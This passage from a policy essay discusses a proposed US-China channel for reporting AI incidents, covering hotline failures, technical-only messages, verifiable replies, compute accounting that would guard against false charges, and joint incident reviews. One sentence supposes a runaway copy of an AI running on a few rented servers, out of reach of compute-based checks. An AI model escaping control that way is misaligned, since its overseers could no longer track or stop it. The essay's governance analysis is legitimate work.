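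These measures help only if the other government answers. Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, recall that China did not answer American calls on the existing hotline after the bombing of its embassy in Belgrade in 1999 or after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided in 2001. Calls on the two countries' defence telephone link require 48 hours' notice. Elmgren and Koh suggest that civilian agencies run the new channel, because governments are quicker to suspend military contacts in a dispute. They also suggest that the agencies use it regularly between emergencies.

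They would also restrict the channel to technical facts and leave disputes about blame and exchanges of intelligence to other forums. Washington would then send the server addresses and times without saying whose model was responsible, and Beijing would work that out for itself. This would make it harder to send a false accusation through the channel and would also make true warnings easier to accept.

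### Believing the answer

Washington would then have to decide whether to believe Beijing's reply. A denial alone would prove little, so a convincing reply would include a step that Washington could observe. For example, Beijing could announce that it would disconnect certain machines at two o'clock, and American technicians could check whether the traffic stopped.

A charge that a state was secretly training a dangerous model would be harder to answer, because there might be no traffic for outsiders to watch. Two reports on how states could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement concentrate on catching cheats. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars to evade detection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes a system of accounts in which one state shows another that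 all its large-scale AI computing went to permitted work.

Such accounts could also protect a state from a false charge. A government accused of a secret training run could show records of what its large computers had been doing at the time. The accused laboratories in Ukraine had no equivalent records. But the states would have to agree on the accounts before any accusation, as Ukraine had accepted nuclear inspections before Russia accused it of making a dirty bomb. A system that covers only large-scale computing might miss a runaway copy of an AI on a few rented servers.

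Someone would have to judge this evidence, and the obvious candidates already have critics. Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American side with technical support from CAISI. That would make sense in Washington, since CAISI already works with the main American developers, but Beijing knows CAISI for its tests of DeepSeek. For the Chinese side, they suggest the foreign ministry with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI in China and which American officials might distrust just as much. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that an agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless both governments have agencies able to evaluate models and define thresholds.

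Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose that the two countries agree on definitions in advance and review incidents together. Over time, these reviews could give each government a record of the other's true and false alarms, which it would need to estimate a likelihood ratio rather than guess it. The record would be reliable only if both sides sometimes admitted that a warning about their own models had been right.
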